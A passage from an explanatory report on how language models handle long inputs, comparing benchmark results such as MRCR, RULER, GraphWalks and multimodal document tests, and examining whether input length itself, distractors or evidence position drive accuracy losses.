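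Such a budget would plausibly help with MRCR. While it reasons, a model can list the otter poems in order, identifying each by its opening words, and each token it writes gives it another chance to look back through the input. Without the list, it has to work out which poem is second as it starts copying.

However, Anthropic's figures for other settings and models do not fit the simplest form of this explanation. Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 and 76.0 at the two lengths without the fixed budget, using "adaptive thinking" at maximum effort, a mode in which the model sets how much it reasons. Sonnet 4.5 had the same 64,000-token budget and scored only 18.5 in the longest range, so the budget was not enough by itself. Perhaps Opus 4.7 reasons less in this mode than Opus 4.6 did on questions that look like simple copying. Recording the length of both models' reasoning on the same prompts could settle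 this.

Anthropic's public response addressed the value of the test more than the cause of the drop. Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's programming tool Claude Code, wrote on X that Anthropic had kept MRCR in the system card for scientific honesty but was phasing it out. He said that the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and that Anthropic cares more about applied work on long inputs than about finding hidden items. He preferred GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can trace links through a large network, and said that Opus 4.7 did very well on long programming tasks inside the company.

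Anthropic did change its policy on MRCR. According to Cherny, it had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model it announced before Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, from May, the only section on long inputs covers GraphWalks. In Meta's comparison, the MRCR entries for the later Opus 5 are blank.

Cherny's argument is strongest for users who give a model a large codebase and ask it to fix a bug. They rarely need to find the fourth of eight identical requests, and can usually identify a passage by its content. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Opus 4.7*, also quotes a customer who found the model's performance on long inputs the most consistent of any model in a test of research tasks, though Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

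Some ordinary work does resemble MRCR, though. A lawyer may have eight drafts of one contract and ask what the third said about termination, and a programmer may want the version of a function from before the last two changes. The drafts share almost all their words, and only their order or date tells them apart. For such material, the fall from 78.3 to 32.2 was a reason to check the new model before switching. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.3 later did well on MRCR without being weak at programming. In Meta's comparison, they scored 73.0 and 75.4 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, against 74.0 for Opus 5.

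### Four million tokens and ten million

On 2 December 2026, Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a model with a window of four million tokens. In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Subquadratic reports that Savant scored 92.6 percent on RULER's 13 tasks at the full four million tokens, in a test it ran itself. That is about 31 times the longest length Hsieh and colleagues tested, 128,000 tokens. If the task settings are the same as theirs, Savant's score is above their threshold of 85.6 percent, so its effective length on RULER is at least four million tokens.

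Subquadratic gives no separate scores for the 13 tasks, so the average does not show whether Savant loses a little on every task or a lot on variable tracking or counting. A model that scored 100 percent on twelve tasks and 3.8 percent on the last would also average 92.6 percent. The company lists no scores for rival models at this length. Two of the models it compares with Savant on other tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, have windows of only a million tokens.

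Savant takes 45 seconds to begin its answer when searching four million tokens, compared with about 10 seconds for one million, so the wait grows only slightly faster than the input. Subquadratic attributes this to a form of sparse attention in which the work of both choosing which tokens to attend to and attending to them grows in proportion to the input's length. In MiniMax's design, by contrast, the index still scores every earlier token for each new one.

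Results for Subquadratic's earlier models varied widely with the type of test. The *SubQ-1.1-Small Model Card* reports that a model trained mainly on inputs of a million tokens, with some training at two million, found a single needle every time in inputs of up to two million tokens and averaged 99.12 percent on RULER's 13 tasks. Another of the company's models did much less well on MRCR v2. Its research version scored 83, but its production version, which customers would have received, scored 65.9 when a third party tested it. The launch page compares these results with GPT-5.5's 74, which only the research version beats.

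Fern, from the start-up Mirendil, has the longest window among these newer models. Mirendil (2026) states in a funding announcement of 12 November that Fern holds up to ten million tokens, enough for days of work by an AI agent. Fern began as a coding model that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing.

Even when an agent's whole history fits into the window, the model still has to find and connect information in it. An agent that has worked for several days needs to find a single old error message, which is close to the simple needle test. It also needs to follow a setting from the file where it was first defined through every later change, which is closer to variable tracking. For the small Qwen model that Verma tested, results on these two tasks already diverged at 16,000 tokens. A user choosing a model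 for ten million tokens therefore needs separate scores at that length for finding single items and for following chains of changes.

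## What happens when an answer depends on much of the input?

A model that can find any single fact in its input without error can still fail a question that depends on several. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled the context window of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with measurements of how strongly drugs act on particular proteins. The model looked up single values with 100 percent accuracy in lists of up to 7,000 facts, but its accuracy was 31.6 percent on questions that linked several facts in the input. Scores on such tasks often fall as inputs grow, even for models from mid-2026, and researchers disagree about how much of the fall comes from length itself.

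### Why finding is the easy part

To find one fact, a model needs one good match between the question and a passage. To follow a chain, as in RULER's variable tracking, it needs several matches in order. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, offer a crude formula for the effect. If a model spread its attention evenly, evidence of s tokens in an input of L tokens would get a share of s/L, and the chance of completing k steps would shrink as

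p ∝ (s / L)ᵏ

An input eight times as long would cut the chance eightfold for one step and 64-fold for two.

Real models concentrate their attention and lose far less than this. Dhara and Sheth gave GPT-4.1 200 questions from SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, and 200 from HotpotQA, where the model must combine passages. As they added irrelevant text to lengthen the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on SQuAD and from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on HotpotQA. These inputs are very short by current standards, and the test may exaggerate the difference between the two drops because it preserves only 256 tokens around the answer. That can leave out another passage that a HotpotQA question needs, so the model has to guess, and every added passage gives it more wrong answers to choose from.

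Counting is hard because of the way attention adds things up. The weights always sum to 1, so the result is an average. Suppose a supplier's name appears n times in a folder, every mention has the same value vector v, and the mentions together take all the weight. Each gets a weight of 1/n, and the result is

Σ (1/n) × v = v

whether n is 10 or 1,000. In this simplified case, one attention step can detect that the supplier appears but not how often. Models can get around the problem by using many layers or by writing a tally as they reason. But a tally takes up output tokens, which are much scarcer than input tokens.

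Errors also compound when a model adds up many items, as they do when it must find every needle. If a model reads each invoice with 99.9 percent accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 500 invoices right only 61 percent of the time.

### Following links in GraphWalks

OpenAI introduced GraphWalks with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The input is a list of one-way links between nodes whose names are meaningless codes. For example, a list might contain a1→b2, a1→c3, b2→d4, c3→d4, c3→e5 and f6→c3. A "parents" question asks which nodes link to a given node. For c3, the answer is a1 and f6, which a model can collect in one pass through the list. A breadth-first search (BFS) question might ask for the nodes exactly two steps from a1. The model must first find b2 and c3, then follow the links from each of them to d4 and e5.

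The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the model also lists b2 and c3 in the example, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.67. The original instructions didn't make clear whether to include such nearer nodes, so Anthropic rewrote them to ask only for nodes at an exact distance. Anthropic also gives full marks for an empty answer when no node qualifies, whereas the published formula gives zero.

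Anthropic released the following F1 scores, out of 100, in June 2026. Mythos 5 is a restricted model that only approved customers can use.

| Task and input length | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| BFS, 256K | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| BFS, 1M | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

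All four models do worse on BFS than on parents questions, and all lose accuracy between 256,000 and a million tokens. At a threshold of 80, Mythos 5 has an effective length of about a million tokens for parents questions but falls just short of the threshold for BFS at that length. Opus 4.8 answers parents questions almost perfectly at 256,000 tokens but scores 16 points lower at a million, so a test that stopped at 256,000 would not have shown this drop.

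Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may have used the original instructions and scoring, which could account for some of the gap between the two companies' scores. This is less likely to explain why GPT-5.5 lost 28 points on BFS as the input grew. As with MRCR, customers cannot repeat the million-token tests on Claude.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger graph, so the problem gets harder as the input gets longer. The scores show how models perform on large graphs, but they don't isolate the effect of length. The objection is weaker for parents questions, which need one step whatever the size of the graph, although a node in a larger graph may have more parents.

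Boris Cherny of Anthropic recommended GraphWalks as a better test than MRCR, but the company soon stopped using it to represent long inputs. In the long-input section of its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported only ProgramBench, and it did the same for Fable 5.1 in September. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code, which Anthropic checks with automated tests. Opus 5 passed 83 percent of the tests after one session of up to a million tokens and 93 percent after five sessions, each with a fresh context window.

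Anthropic argues that ProgramBench is close to how customers use long inputs. However, it is a poor test of how length affects performance, because the sessions vary in length, Anthropic does not break down the scores by length, and a model can reopen a file instead of relying on the copy in its context. It also separates models less clearly than million-token BFS, where Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 11 points. In the first ProgramBench session, the gap was only 4 points, 84 percent to 80 percent.

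### Questions about real documents and long records

OOLONG, which Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues published in 2025, tests counting and comparison. In its synthetic part, the model reads a long list of short texts and answers questions about the list as a whole, such as which category is most common. The texts are unlabeled, so the model has to categorize each one before it can count. The other part uses transcripts of people playing a role-playing game. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now more than a year old, all scored below 50 percent on both parts.

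AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about sets of real documents, including company reports and legal texts. The sets average about 100,000 tokens. No single passage states the answer, so the model must work it out from several places. A good score is evidence that a model reads carefully when a tenth of a million-token window is full, but it is little evidence of how well the model handles longer inputs.

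LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents, conversations, code and tables, with inputs from 8,000 to two million words. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent. When Bai, Tu and colleagues published it in 2024, human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7 percent, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 57.7 percent.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) gives more recent scores for open models. In it, the Youtu Foundation Model Team at the Chinese company Tencent describes a new open multimodal model and compares it with others on text inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. The team tested base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and ran them without reasoning. The table shows the three models the team also tested on images, and two DeepSeek models with million-token windows for comparison. The RULER and MRCR columns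 give scores on the needle and tracking tests from the previous section. For MRCR, the team combined settings with two, four and eight needles.

| Base model | Window | RULER, 128K | RULER, 256K | LongBench v2, short | LongBench v2, medium | MRCR, 128K–256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256K | 87.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 | 32.6 | 15.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 256K | 90.6 | 87.3 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 18.0 |
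| Youtu-VL 2.0 | 256K | 88.6 | 83.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1M | 90.4 | 90.3 | 52.2 | 43.3 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1M | 93.9 | 92.8 | 51.7 | 40.9 | 22.8 |

The DeepSeek models' RULER scores barely drop between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, while the three multimodal models lose about three to five points as they reach the end of their windows. On LongBench v2, MiMo-V2.5, which has the shorter window, has the best medium-length score, but it is still below 50 percent. The same models score above 80 on RULER at twice the length.

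The Youtu team presents it as a strength that its model scores nearly the same on LongBench v2's short inputs, of up to about 32,000 tokens, and its medium ones, of up to 128,000. But the two groups have only 180 and 215 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three and a half points. The groups also contain different questions, and the medium ones may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop of nearly 11 points is harder to attribute to chance, but it could also come from the difference in questions.

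The team left out the longest LongBench v2 questions, most of which exceed 256,000 tokens, and MRCR prompts that were too long. At 512,000 and a million tokens, it measured only the speed of Youtu-VL 2.0 and an older Qwen model, and it warns that those runs are not evidence of accuracy. The accuracy comparison therefore covers only a quarter of the DeepSeek models' windows. Low scores for base models are also weak evidence about finished products, which can reason before they answer.

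### Does length itself do the damage?

To isolate the effect of input length, Chroma kept questions and evidence the same while padding the input to different lengths. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The questions covered two collections of text, start-up essays and scientific papers. For each question, Chroma wrote eight pieces of evidence, called needles, some that closely matched the question's wording and others that matched only its meaning. It tested each combination at 11 needle positions and eight input lengths, up to the limit of each model's window, totaling 194,480 requests.

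The better models found even the loosely matching needles in short inputs. As the input grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for needles that matched the question less closely.

Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave a professor's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Chroma sells search databases, so it benefits if customers believe filling the window is risky, but it released its code so others can check the results.

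Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that longer inputs lower a model's performance even when it retrieves all the evidence. They split ordinary problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question, and counted retrieval as successful only if every token matched.

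With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percent. On a task that required adding three of 50 listed numbers, its score started at 96 and fell by 59 points within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8. Du and colleagues found performance losses of 13.9 to 85 percent across five models and all the tasks.

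They also replaced the filler with blank spaces, which contain nothing to distract a model. In one example, a model read that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, it restated all of this correctly, worked out that x2 is 100, and then declared that it did not have the value of x2. With 30,000 spaces, the scores of closed models changed by these amounts, in points:

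| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 0.0 | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| General knowledge | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
| Programming | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

These results vary too much to support a general law. Gemini improved at mathematics, while Claude 3.5's scores collapsed on one task but held up on the others. Claude's scores for adding numbers and for programming are identical at every length, including the starting score of 90.2, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake.

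The strongest evidence that length alone affects accuracy comes from a third version, in which Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Their position numbers stayed as far apart as before, and accuracy still fell.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) repeated the masked test and confirmed losses of 11 to 18 points on general-knowledge questions with 30,000 masked tokens, but disputes what the test shows. In a separate retrieval task, a small Qwen model lost 46 points when Liu masked 32,000 tokens of filler, but none when the filler was visible. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training. That gap may cause the loss, which would fit the finding by An and colleagues that unfamiliar distances hurt a model's performance.

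In the main experiment, Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the river's code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words, or made of statements in the same form about 51 nouns. By chance, some of these statements gave the river a different code. The small Qwen model answered almost perfectly with neutral text at every length up to 32,000 tokens, but with similar statements its accuracy was 11 to 21 percent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

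The softmax formula makes this result plausible. Suppose the evidence has a relevance score 15 higher than each of a million neutral tokens. Its share of the attention is

e¹⁵ / (e¹⁵ + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.77

If the input also contains three rivals with the same score as the evidence, the share falls to

e¹⁵ / (4e¹⁵ + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.23

so three rivals do more harm than a million irrelevant tokens. Across 126,473 trials on five small models, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in loss, and the length of the input explained 2 to 8 percent. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the result shows that low attention predicts failure but doesn't prove that it causes it.

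In Liu's tests, almost all the accuracy lost to competing statements came from those that gave the river another code. Statements that only looked similar had little effect in the shorter tests, where models answered 97 to 100 percent of questions correctly as long as no statement contradicted the evidence. An input of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 contradictory statements on average, and Liu describes nothing in the text that marks one code as the true one, so even a reader who remembered every word could not have known which to choose. Chroma's distractors are a fairer test because a careful reader can rule them out, and they did lower accuracy.

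Zahn and Chana's test is consistent with this. It included 1,000 drug facts with nearly identical wording, but each combination of drug, protein and type of test had only one value. Sonnet 4.5 made no errors. The same model did very badly on MRCR, which requires it to tell identical requests apart.

The studies suggest that irrelevant text does little harm when a model only has to look something up under an exact name, but they leave open whether length harms reasoning. Liu tested general-knowledge questions with visible filler, and only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, random neutral text lowered a small model's score from 59.1 to 57.5 percent, while blank spaces lowered it to 36.0 percent. Blank spaces are evidently an unusual input, which weakens one of Du and colleagues' arguments. Their result with ordinary essays as filler still stands, because Liu ran no comparable test.

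Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They told GPT-4o to copy out the relevant evidence first, then gave it that evidence and the question in a new, short prompt. This raised its RULER scores by up to 4 percent.

### Does it matter where the evidence is?

The 2024 paper *Lost in the Middle* made the position of evidence in the input a standard concern. In inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, models used evidence best when it was near the beginning or end, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U shape. Later researchers often did not find this effect, especially in inputs of around 100,000 tokens.

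Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that the studies disagreed because they filled different shares of the window. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and filled between 6 and 100 percent of each window. The evidence came first, in the middle or last. To measure the U shape, they added up how far the first and last positions beat the middle:

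intensity = (first − middle) + (last − middle)

and set the result to zero unless both beat it. For example, invented accuracies of 90, 70 and 85 percent give 35 points.

All six models had the U shape when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of early positions faded, but late positions kept theirs. If the accuracies in the example became 68, 70 and 85 percent, the intensity would be zero, but accuracy would still be 15 points higher for evidence at the end than in the middle. A paper that reports no "lost in the middle" effect may therefore still have found a strong position effect.

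An and colleagues' account of training could explain the change. Models are trained least on the longest distances, and when the question comes last, the beginning of a nearly full window is furthest from it. For a user of an open model with a nearly full window, the safest place for important material is just before the question.

Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with a simple question about a fact it depended on. Models rarely reasoned correctly when they failed the simple question, and most of the position effect in reasoning disappeared when they answered it correctly. Finding the evidence may therefore be necessary for correct reasoning, which is compatible with Du and colleagues' claim that it is not enough.

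Two other studies found no such effect. Chroma saw no notable difference among its 11 needle positions. Zahn and Chana saw none in Sonnet 4.5 with up to 194,984 tokens of facts, or 97.5 percent of its 200,000-token window. But Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly, so their test shows only that exact lookup was easy for that model at any position. Position might still matter for harder questions, on which the model does make errors.

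GPT-4o scored 0 percent on the same facts in all five runs with 3,000 of them. Those facts take up about 84,000 tokens by Claude's count, well within GPT-4o's context window. A model with a position bias would normally still get the facts in favoured positions right, so a score of exactly zero suggests some other failure.

Evidence on full windows is thin partly because tests are expensive. Veseli and colleagues put the cost of their experiments on GPT-4 Turbo, which has a 128,000-token window, at about $10,000.

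### Which findings carry over to late 2026

The best-supported finding for recent models is that accuracy falls on multi-step tasks as inputs grow. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both lose accuracy on GraphWalks, although the newer of the two loses less. In the Youtu team's comparison, open base models from 2026 also do worse on MRCR with longer inputs. Muse Spark 1.3's MRCR scores stay nearly flat up to a million tokens, so the decline is avoidable on at least one hard task. However, Meta's result covers choosing among similar passages, not counting or adding.

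The controlled studies tested older models. Chroma's newest models date from mid-2025, and the models tested by Du and Veseli and their colleagues are no newer. Liu's paper appeared in November 2026, but its main experiments used five models with at most three billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. It therefore repeats the masked-filler result on other small models but does not show that the result holds for large ones.

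None of these studies includes Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. These models may well be less affected by length alone, since a model that reasons at length can copy out the evidence before using it, much as in Du and colleagues' remedy. Reasoning cannot resolve contradictory statements if nothing in the input shows which one is right.

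## How well do models read hundreds of images and pages?

Closed models from the first half of 2026 correctly answer most questions about scanned documents when the input is about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 50 pages at good resolution. On two sets of such questions, GPT-5.5 scored 86 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79, while Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the comparison, scored 57. There is little evidence on longer inputs. The longest tests of page images reach 512,000 tokens and used small open models. Models also make many more mistakes reading page images than reading the same words as text.

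### Picture needles in 2024

MM-NIAH, a needle test from 2024, used web pages that mix text and pictures as its haystack, with inputs of 1,000 to 72,000 tokens. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) describes its two kinds of needle. A text needle was a short statement such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse", and the model had to say what the beacon was. For an image needle, the testers pasted a small picture into one of the pictures on the web pages, and the model had to pick the matching picture from several options. Gemini 1.5 did no better than guessing on the image needles, although it found more than 99 percent of text needles in Google's own tests that year.

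MMNeedle, also from 2024, gave a model a set of images and a description of one of them, and asked the model to locate it. GPT-4o was right 97.0 percent of the time with ten images, but 26.9 percent of the time when each image was a grid of sixteen smaller ones. The grids raised the number of possible locations from 10 to 160, so some of the drop came from a harder search and some from more crowded pictures.

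A third test, Visual Haystacks, asks yes-or-no questions about one picture in a collection, for example whether the picture with a truck in it also shows a dog. *ReToken* (2026) lists scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the input held only the relevant picture, the model answered 88.4 percent of the questions correctly. With 100 pictures it answered 57.4 percent correctly, and a coin toss would give 50. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

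accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this estimate, Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer about 77 percent of the questions without guessing when given one picture, and 15 percent when given 100. The 99 irrelevant pictures therefore caused most of its errors on the large collection.

### Five tasks at five lengths

In May 2025 Wang and colleagues combined Visual Haystacks and MM-NIAH with other tasks in *MMLONGBENCH*. It has 13,331 examples, all of them available at five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and covers five types of task:

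- In the knowledge task, a question comes with a picture, for example of a building, and asks who designed it. The answer is in a Wikipedia passage among many irrelevant ones.
- The needle task asks the model to find, count or reason about hidden items.
- In the classification task, the input shows up to about 500 labelled pictures of cars, food, places or species, and the model must label a new one. The labels are numbers, so the model cannot fall back on names it already knows.
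- The summary task uses government reports and legal files in PDF form.
- The document task asks questions about PDFs and slide decks. The researchers cut long documents down around the pages with the answer and padded short ones with other documents.

They tested 46 models on a random 100 examples from each of the 16 datasets. These are the average scores of some of them:

| Model | Type | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
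|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 70.4 | 69.7 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | 64.8 | 63.7 | 63.2 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 65.9 | 64.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | open | 64.2 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 60.4 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | open | 64.5 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 49.8 |
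| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 57.4 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Ovis2-8B | open | 58.0 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 31.3 | 23.8 |

The gap between closed and open models grew with context length. The best open model in the table was nine points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8,000 tokens and 25 points behind at 128,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has no average beyond 16,000 tokens because Anthropic accepted at most 100 images per request at the time.

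Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to improve as the input grows, but the summary task explains this. The researchers shortened documents by cutting off the end, so at 8,000 tokens a model saw only the opening pages of what it had to summarise. Scores by task show the effect, with the score at 8,000 tokens first and the score at 128,000 second:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
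| Knowledge | 79.8 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 67.3 | 64.3 → 46.9 |
| Needles | 84.7 → 73.4 | 79.6 → 57.1 | 63.9 → 38.9 |
| Classification | 99.5 → 94.2 | 99.0 → 88.4 | 98.5 → 80.8 |
| Summaries | 32.0 → 65.3 | 25.1 → 42.4 | 25.1 → 39.1 |
| Documents | 71.5 → 70.4 | 67.8 → 59.2 | 69.2 → 53.8 |

Without the summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average falls from 83.9 to 80.2, GPT-4o's from 81.7 to 68.0 and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 74.0 to 55.1. All three models get worse with length, though Gemini only slightly.

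Part of the drop in classification scores occurs because shorter inputs give the model fewer labels to choose from. If 128,000 tokens hold about 500 pictures, 8,000 tokens hold about 30, which is fewer than the 50 classes in each dataset. This cannot account for the worst results. Ovis2-8B, a small open model, fell from 94.5 percent to 1.0 percent, below the 2 percent expected from choosing at random among 50 labels.

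Some needle tests were very hard. In one part of Visual Haystacks, the model must check several relevant pictures in the collection. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 struggled to pass 80 percent with only about 22 pictures, and most models did little better than a coin toss. On MM-NIAH, most models scored below 30 at counting needles and below 40 at reasoning about them. Wang and colleagues found that needle scores were poor predictors of performance on the other tasks, because nearly all the models did so badly that their scores barely differed. Scores on the document task were the best single predictor.

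Reasoning before answering helped. At 128,000 tokens, the version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons first averaged 68.5, against 59.6 for the ordinary version. Its lead was 25 points on summaries and 10 on documents, and much smaller on the other tasks.

### Newer models on long documents

While developing MMProLong, Wang and colleagues ran newer models on the document task. Two of its datasets have scores for every model at both lengths. One is MMLongBench-Doc, an older and separate collection of PDFs despite its name, and the other is LongDocURL, which has longer documents. The third dataset, slide decks, has no result for the GPT models at 128,000 tokens, so the averages here leave it out:

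| Model | Type | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 92.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | closed | 76.9 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 67.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | open | 55.5 | 51.3 |

GPT-5.5 scored far higher than GPT-5.4, but its score fell by almost seven points when the input doubled, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not fall. With a threshold of 90, GPT-5.5's effective length on these questions would be at least 64,000 tokens but less than 128,000. None of the other models reached 90 at either length.

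These numbers are not comparable with those from 2025. Both studies tested several of the same models on the document task, and at 128,000 tokens most of them scored higher in the later study, by up to about ten points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, averaged 48.7 over the three document datasets in 2025 and 58.9 in 2026. Differences in how the researchers ran the models can evidently change scores as much as a new generation of models does.

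*SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 invented reports written and laid out by an AI system. The reports have 24 to 91 pages, with about 20,600 words and 17 charts on average. The program that draws each chart also keeps the numbers behind it, so the researchers know the right answer to every question without reading it off the picture. The models were given only page images. Another model, GPT-5, graded each answer from 0 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as correct.

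| Model | Type | Single pages (DocVQA) | *SynthDocBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 93.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | open | – | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 96.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | – | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 92.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 92.0 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 93.7 | 8.1 |

DocVQA, the older test in the middle column, asks about one page at a time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on it but answered only one question in twelve correctly on the long reports. Five of six models did worst when the evidence was in the middle third of a report, and five of six did worse on late pages than on early ones, by up to 8.3 points.

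The ranking of closed models here needs careful interpretation because the researchers joined five pages into one strip, up to 7,900 pixels tall, to meet the input limits of all the models. Anthropic shrinks images for Sonnet 4.5 until the longer side is at most 1,568 pixels. Each page would then be about 314 pixels tall, and lowercase letters in ordinary type would be about two pixels tall. If so, Sonnet 4.5's low score is mostly a result of blurred pages and is weak evidence of how well it handles long inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had only about 224 tokens for each page at Google's default setting, yet it scored highest, so a small token budget does not always stop a model from reading a page.

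### Secret words in company reports

*Document Haystack*, an Amazon benchmark by Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues, uses the annual reports of 25 companies, each trimmed to eight lengths between 5 and 200 pages. Some pages contain an added sentence, such as "The secret sport is 'basketball'", in varying colours, sizes, fonts and positions, and the model must name the secret sport. In a parallel set of documents, a picture of a basketball replaces the word. The two sets together have 400 documents and 8,250 questions.

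The models received the pages as images. For the needles made only of words, the researchers also ran the same questions on text that a program had extracted from the PDFs. The table gives the percentage of needles each model found:

| Model and input | 25 pages | 50 pages | 100 pages | 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite, extracted text | 98.9 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| Nova Lite, words in page images | 85.0 | 76.6 | 69.6 | 62.9 |
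| Nova Lite, words and picture | 61.4 | 52.2 | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted text | 99.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, words in page images | 82.7 | 64.0 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, words and picture | 67.4 | 56.8 | 43.5 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, extracted text | 97.9 | 98.4 | 97.5 | – |
| GPT-4o mini, words in page images | 89.3 | 86.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini, words and picture | 39.4 | 26.9 | – | – |

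The table leaves out documents of 5 and 10 pages because their needles are easier. Those documents hold only five or ten needles, from categories such as fruit or sport, while documents of 25 pages or more also have five secret animals and five secret objects. If a document has only one fruit, a model can answer by spotting any picture of a fruit, but with five animals it has to read the words beside each picture. If the comparison began at five pages, some of the effect of harder questions would be mistaken for an effect of length.

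Between 25 and 200 pages, Nova Lite lost 9 points on extracted text and 22 on page images. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 8 points on text and 31 on images. Token count can't explain Gemini's larger loss on images, because the images took up fewer tokens than the text. At 258 tokens a page, 200 page images come to 51,600 tokens, about 5 percent of the model's million-token window. GPT-4o mini, with a window of 128,000 tokens, could take the extracted text of 100 pages but not of 150, which implies at least 170,000 tokens for 200 pages. Gemini missed 8 percent of the needles in the text version and 48 percent in the images, even though the text was more than three times as many tokens.

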